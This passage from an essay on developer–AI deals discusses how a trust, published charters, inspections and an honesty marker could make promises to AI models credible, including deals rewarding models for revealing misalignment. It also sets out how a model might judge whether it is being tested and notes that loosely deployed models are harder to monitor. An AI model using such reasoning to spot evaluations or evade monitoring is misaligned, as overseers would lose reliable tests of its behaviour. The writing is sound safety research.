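Publishing the charter, the trust agreement and the annual inspection results would let lawyers and journalists check the arrangement, but a model would still have reason to suspect that it was being tested. The *Proposal*'s author agrees with a commenter that this is a big problem and has no clever solution.

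The published documents should persuade a model more if it thinks the developer is unlikely to have forged them. To use invented figures, suppose the model starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the promise is real. If it is real, the model is certain to see the documents. If it is not, there is a 40% chance that the developer has forged them for a test. After seeing the documents, the model should put the chance that the promise is real at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71%. If the chance of forgery were only 5%, the figure would rise to about 95%.

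A long public history makes forgery less likely. The trust could publish a report every year, and its critics, lawsuits and refusals would leave traces on many independent websites. Redwood Research notes that a foundation's presence in the training data could add credibility. But a developer chooses that data, and researchers sometimes train models on invented facts. A model that knows about this practice has reason to doubt even a detailed history.

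The company could promise never to use forged versions of the trust's documents or messages in its tests. The trust's engineer would inspect samples of test records and report any breach. Redwood Research similarly suggests that developers could reserve a special marker that only they can put in a prompt, and adopt a norm of never lying when it is present. The model still has to rely on the developer to follow the norm, but a public record of outside inspections would make lying riskier for the developer.

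A model's access to the outside world also affects how well it can check what the developer tells it. The *Proposal* distinguishes "tight" deployments, in which the developer filters and edits everything the model reads, from "loose" ones, in which the model can browse the internet and talk to people. A model in a loose deployment could look up the company's charter and question a trustee. Faking a live video call with someone the model trusts is much harder than faking an email from them, although AI-generated video has made the difference smaller. A model in a loose deployment would also be harder to monitor, so a developer should not loosen its controls merely to prove its own honesty.

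Kept promises may be the most persuasive evidence, and Redwood Research sees deals with immediate payouts as a way to build a record of keeping them. The trust could publicly confirm each payment, and later models would learn of it in training. The *Proposal*'s author now thinks that most of the credibility will come from particular people keeping their promises rather than from legal mechanisms. If so, the choice of trustees and enforcers matters more to a model than the charter's wording, though the wording determines what those people can do when the company disagrees with them.

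How much a model has to believe a promise depends on what the promise is for. Offering a model protection in exchange for revealing its misalignment won't work if the model thinks the trust is fictional. But a developer that keeps weights because the model might have interests of its own can protect any such interests even if the model never hears of the Class G share.
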